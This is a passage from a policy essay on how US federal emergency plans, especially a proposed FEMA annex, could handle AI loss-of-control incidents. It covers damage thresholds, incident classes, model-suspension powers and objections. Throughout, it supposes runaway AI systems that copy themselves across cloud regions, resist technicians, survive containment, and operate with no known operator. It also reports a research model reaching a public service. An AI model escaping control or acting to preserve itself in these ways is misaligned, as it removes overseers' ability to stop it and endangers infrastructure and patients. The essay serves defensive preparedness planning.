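They borrowed a federal damage threshold to separate deviation from bounded loss of control. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security set out how much damage would make various hazards national-level events. The threshold was $1 billion in economic losses for a cyberattack on data, or about $1.4 billion after inflation, but only $100 million for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The lower threshold might therefore suit an AI system that disrupted a power grid.

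A great advantage of a dollar threshold is that officials already use such figures, but it works less well as an alarm. If an AI failure cost 5,000 hospitals $50,000 a day each, or $250 million a day in total, losses would not pass $1.4 billion until the sixth day. A runaway system that had not yet done any damage would not meet the threshold.

Stix and colleagues also had little to test the threshold on. They reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to estimate in dollars. The estimates ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, so even the lowest is more than twenty times the threshold. They used the same dollar estimate for how bad each scenario was and for how hard it would be to stop. Their results therefore cannot identify incidents that would cost little but that nobody could stop, which responders would particularly want to know about.

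Two proposals address who should act. One is *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, who work with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institution. It recommends making the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the lead agency for AI risks. It estimates that a staff of 100, including ten specialists in cyber risks and ten in biological risks, would cost $34.2 million a year, or $342,000 per person. The budget includes liaison staff but has no separate line for emergency responders.

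CAISI's proposed role is mainly to understand AI before something goes wrong. For the response, Egan and colleagues rely more on CISA, which would revise its cyber playbooks with help from AI companies and lead regular exercises. The playbooks would define an AI incident to include attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures that threaten infrastructure or national security. The third category would fill much of the gap in the federal cyber plan. Egan and colleagues also want a review board that could demand evidence after an incident.

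*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents by how drastic a response they justify. Class 0 incidents require measures at no more than one data center, and the developer can often handle them alone. Class 1 incidents justify serious restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down a cloud region or part of a network. Class 2 incidents justify a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. Each step up needs approval from a higher level of government.

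This classification complements the dollar threshold. A system that had copied itself into several cloud regions but done only $10 million in damage would count as a deviation by cost, yet stopping it could require Class 1 measures. Planners can also use the classes to judge how much harm the response itself could do. A Class 2 shutdown would be a catastrophe, and FEMA would need its power-outage annex and most of its other annexes to deal with the results.

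### A draft annex in seven parts

The table sketches what an annex could contain, based on these proposals and the gaps that earlier emergencies and the 2026 incidents exposed. None of the researchers has proposed an annex in this form.

| Part | What the annex could provide | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Activation if nobody can confirm that a harmful AI system has stopped, or if one AI fault disrupts essential services in several states | No |
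| Lead | Homeland Security coordinates; FEMA looks after people; the FBI investigates crimes | No |
| Technical team | Specialists from CAISI, CISA and outside firms, on call | No, but it needs money |
| Power over the source | Short, renewable orders to suspend a particular model | Yes |
| Company duties | A call within an hour, a contact on duty at all times, preserved records | Yes, to make them compulsory |
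| Public warning | Prepared messages on which products to stop using and which to leave on | No |
| End of the emergency | Restrictions lifted in stages after independent checks | No |

The trigger is not based on a dollar figure because officials will not have one on the first morning. The September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot service would not have activated the annex, since the company stopped the training run itself. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not have activated it either. A medical chatbot that recommended fatal doses in several states would activate it even if nobody had broken into a computer. AI agents with no known operator would also activate it, because nobody could confirm that they had stopped. Officials could still use the $1.4 billion figure later to help decide how much money and staff to commit.

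Homeland Security is better suited than CAISI to lead the response, because it already contains FEMA and CISA, and Directive 5 already makes its Secretary the main federal coordinator. CAISI's staff understand models but have little experience of running emergencies, and a center of 100 people could not manage a response in fifty states while also examining the model. CAISI would be more useful running the technical team, much as the EPA did in East Palestine. A President could always choose a different lead. The annex would only name one for the first hours, before anyone had asked the President.

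A technical team could be small. Twenty AI scientists would cost $6.84 million a year at the staff costs that Egan and colleagues used. They could spend most of their time testing models and train for emergencies a few weeks a year, as many volunteer responders do. They would need to be able to question a developer's account of what its model had done, recognize the same model on someone else's servers, and judge whether an older version was safe to restore. Engineers from competing AI companies could help with some of this, but the developer would understandably object to showing them its model.

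Legal authority is the hardest part. Wasil and colleagues would have the government halt work on a dangerous system and secure its files within 48 hours. No federal law clearly lets an official order that, and an annex cannot create that authority.

Congress could pass an AI law that allows short, renewable orders, as the grid emergency law does. It might let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer or cloud company to suspend one named model, after a written finding by the President and with quick court review. Congress could divide the authority using Gruetzemacher's classes. The company would act alone in Class 0, the Secretary could issue orders in Class 1, and only the President could approve orders in Class 2.

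An official might use such a power against a company the administration disliked, or respond to a false alarm by shutting down a model that hospitals needed. The law could require an estimate of the harm a shutdown would cause, with the health department's advice if patients were at risk. The power would also do nothing about copies of the model in other countries, where it may be needed most.

Some company duties could begin as voluntary agreements. For example, companies could have an engineer available by phone at any hour without new legislation. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise an alarm, which would help if managers preferred to keep quiet. Preserved records matter because investigators may have no other way to tell whether a person directed the model.

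Public messages can be written in advance with blanks for the product's name. The people who wrote the contradictory announcements about encryption in late 2026 were working under pressure.

The last part of the annex would set the conditions for ending the response. Gruetzemacher argues that officials should keep restrictions in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting them too early could let it return. That is sensible when the threat is a capable AI system trying to survive. But complete proof may be impossible, and a hospital cannot stay offline for a year while investigators look for it. An annex could let essential services reconnect first, under close monitoring, and continue the search for any remaining threat after the emergency shelters close.

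### Why another plan might go unread

The all-hazards objection to the AI annex is that almost everyone in the response could ignore it. FEMA's power-outage annex, for example, already covers outages from any cause. The Congressional Research Service reports that Deanne Criswell, who ran FEMA under President Biden, told Congress that other agencies kept asking for FEMA's help because it was good at "establishing a coordination and a collaboration function". That skill did not depend on an annex for each new problem. FEMA's Y2K supplement also left the general plan's structure unchanged.

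Plans also have a poor record of reaching the people who need them. Responders to the anthrax letters hardly knew that the federal plan could help them. Exercises don't guarantee readiness either. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* reports that federal agencies were still largely unprepared for Hurricane Katrina after two large national drills, known as TOPOFF. According to Domestic Preparedness, federal planners have updated the frameworks, operational plans and annexes several times since 2011, and the people who have to keep up with them might reasonably object to adding another.

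An AI annex could also go out of date unusually fast. FEMA reviews the general plan every four years, and AI companies replace their leading models several times in that period. Instructions for containing the models of 2026 might be useless or harmful by 2030.

A more practical worry is that responders would have to know the cause of an emergency before they could choose the plan. If a city lost power and nobody knew why, officials could spend hours arguing about whether it was an AI incident, a cyber incident or an ordinary fault, while people still needed generators. FEMA, which has a fifth fewer staff than in early 2025, would also have to take somebody off hurricane planning to write the annex.

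### Why a source that keeps acting is different

Supporters of an annex can point to the hazards that already have one. Four of the five existing annexes deal with something that stays dangerous after the first harm. Contaminated food remains on the shelves, a pathogen spreads, radioactive dust settles on the street, and a tank keeps leaking. Responders need special instructions because they have to work near the hazard and careless work can spread it. The fifth annex, on power outages, deals with the loss of a service.

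A runaway AI system belongs with those four because it could still be in a hospital's network when technicians arrived to restore the records. Unlike radioactive dust, it could also respond to what the technicians did. In the reconstruction of RAND's exercise, utility crews repaired a substation without knowing whether the attacker could shut it down again, and more generators would not have helped them find out.

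Copying adds to the difficulty because, as Wasil and colleagues note, nobody can "unrelease" a model's files once someone has stolen or published them. Unlike an oil company, which can direct responders to its well, a developer whose model has been copied may not know where to send them, so agencies would have to start searching without its guidance. They would search much better if they had already agreed on who would look and how to share what they found.

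This argument does not justify an annex for every AI incident. If a faulty control program blacks out a region and the utility switches the program off, the existing plans are enough. They are nearly enough for an ordinary outage at an AI provider, if CISA knows whom to call. Loss of control is the clearest case for an annex under FEMA's own test. A widely used model that gives dangerous advice is a weaker case because the developer can normally withdraw it, but responders would still need someone to tell them what else it might get wrong.

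The objections are more persuasive against a long annex than a short one. A document of ten or fifteen pages could name the lead, list the contacts, state the trigger and explain how to check that an AI system had stopped. It could leave shelter, medicine and power to the existing plans. Most of it would stay current when new models were released because it would describe jobs instead of techniques, and officials could update the telephone numbers every few months.

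A short annex could also avoid the argument about causes. FEMA already adds the cyber plan's coordinating groups to a power-outage response when a cyberattack is involved. It could add the AI team in the same way, on suspicion that AI was involved, while generators were still being delivered. It could then release the team if the cause turned out to be unrelated to AI.

FEMA's next review of the general plan, due in 2027, is a better opportunity to add all this than CISA's revision of the federal cyber plan, which has been under way since 2024 and is not finished. Using the cyber plan would avoid the need for a separate document and involve people who already work together, but that plan is poorly suited to cases where a model gives harmful advice without having been hacked.

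Without a new law, the government would still have to ask companies to cooperate, even if it had an annex. The annex would have to state this plainly, or governors might assume that federal officials could shut the AI system down. Even so, it would specify whom a state emergency manager should call, which the present plans do not.
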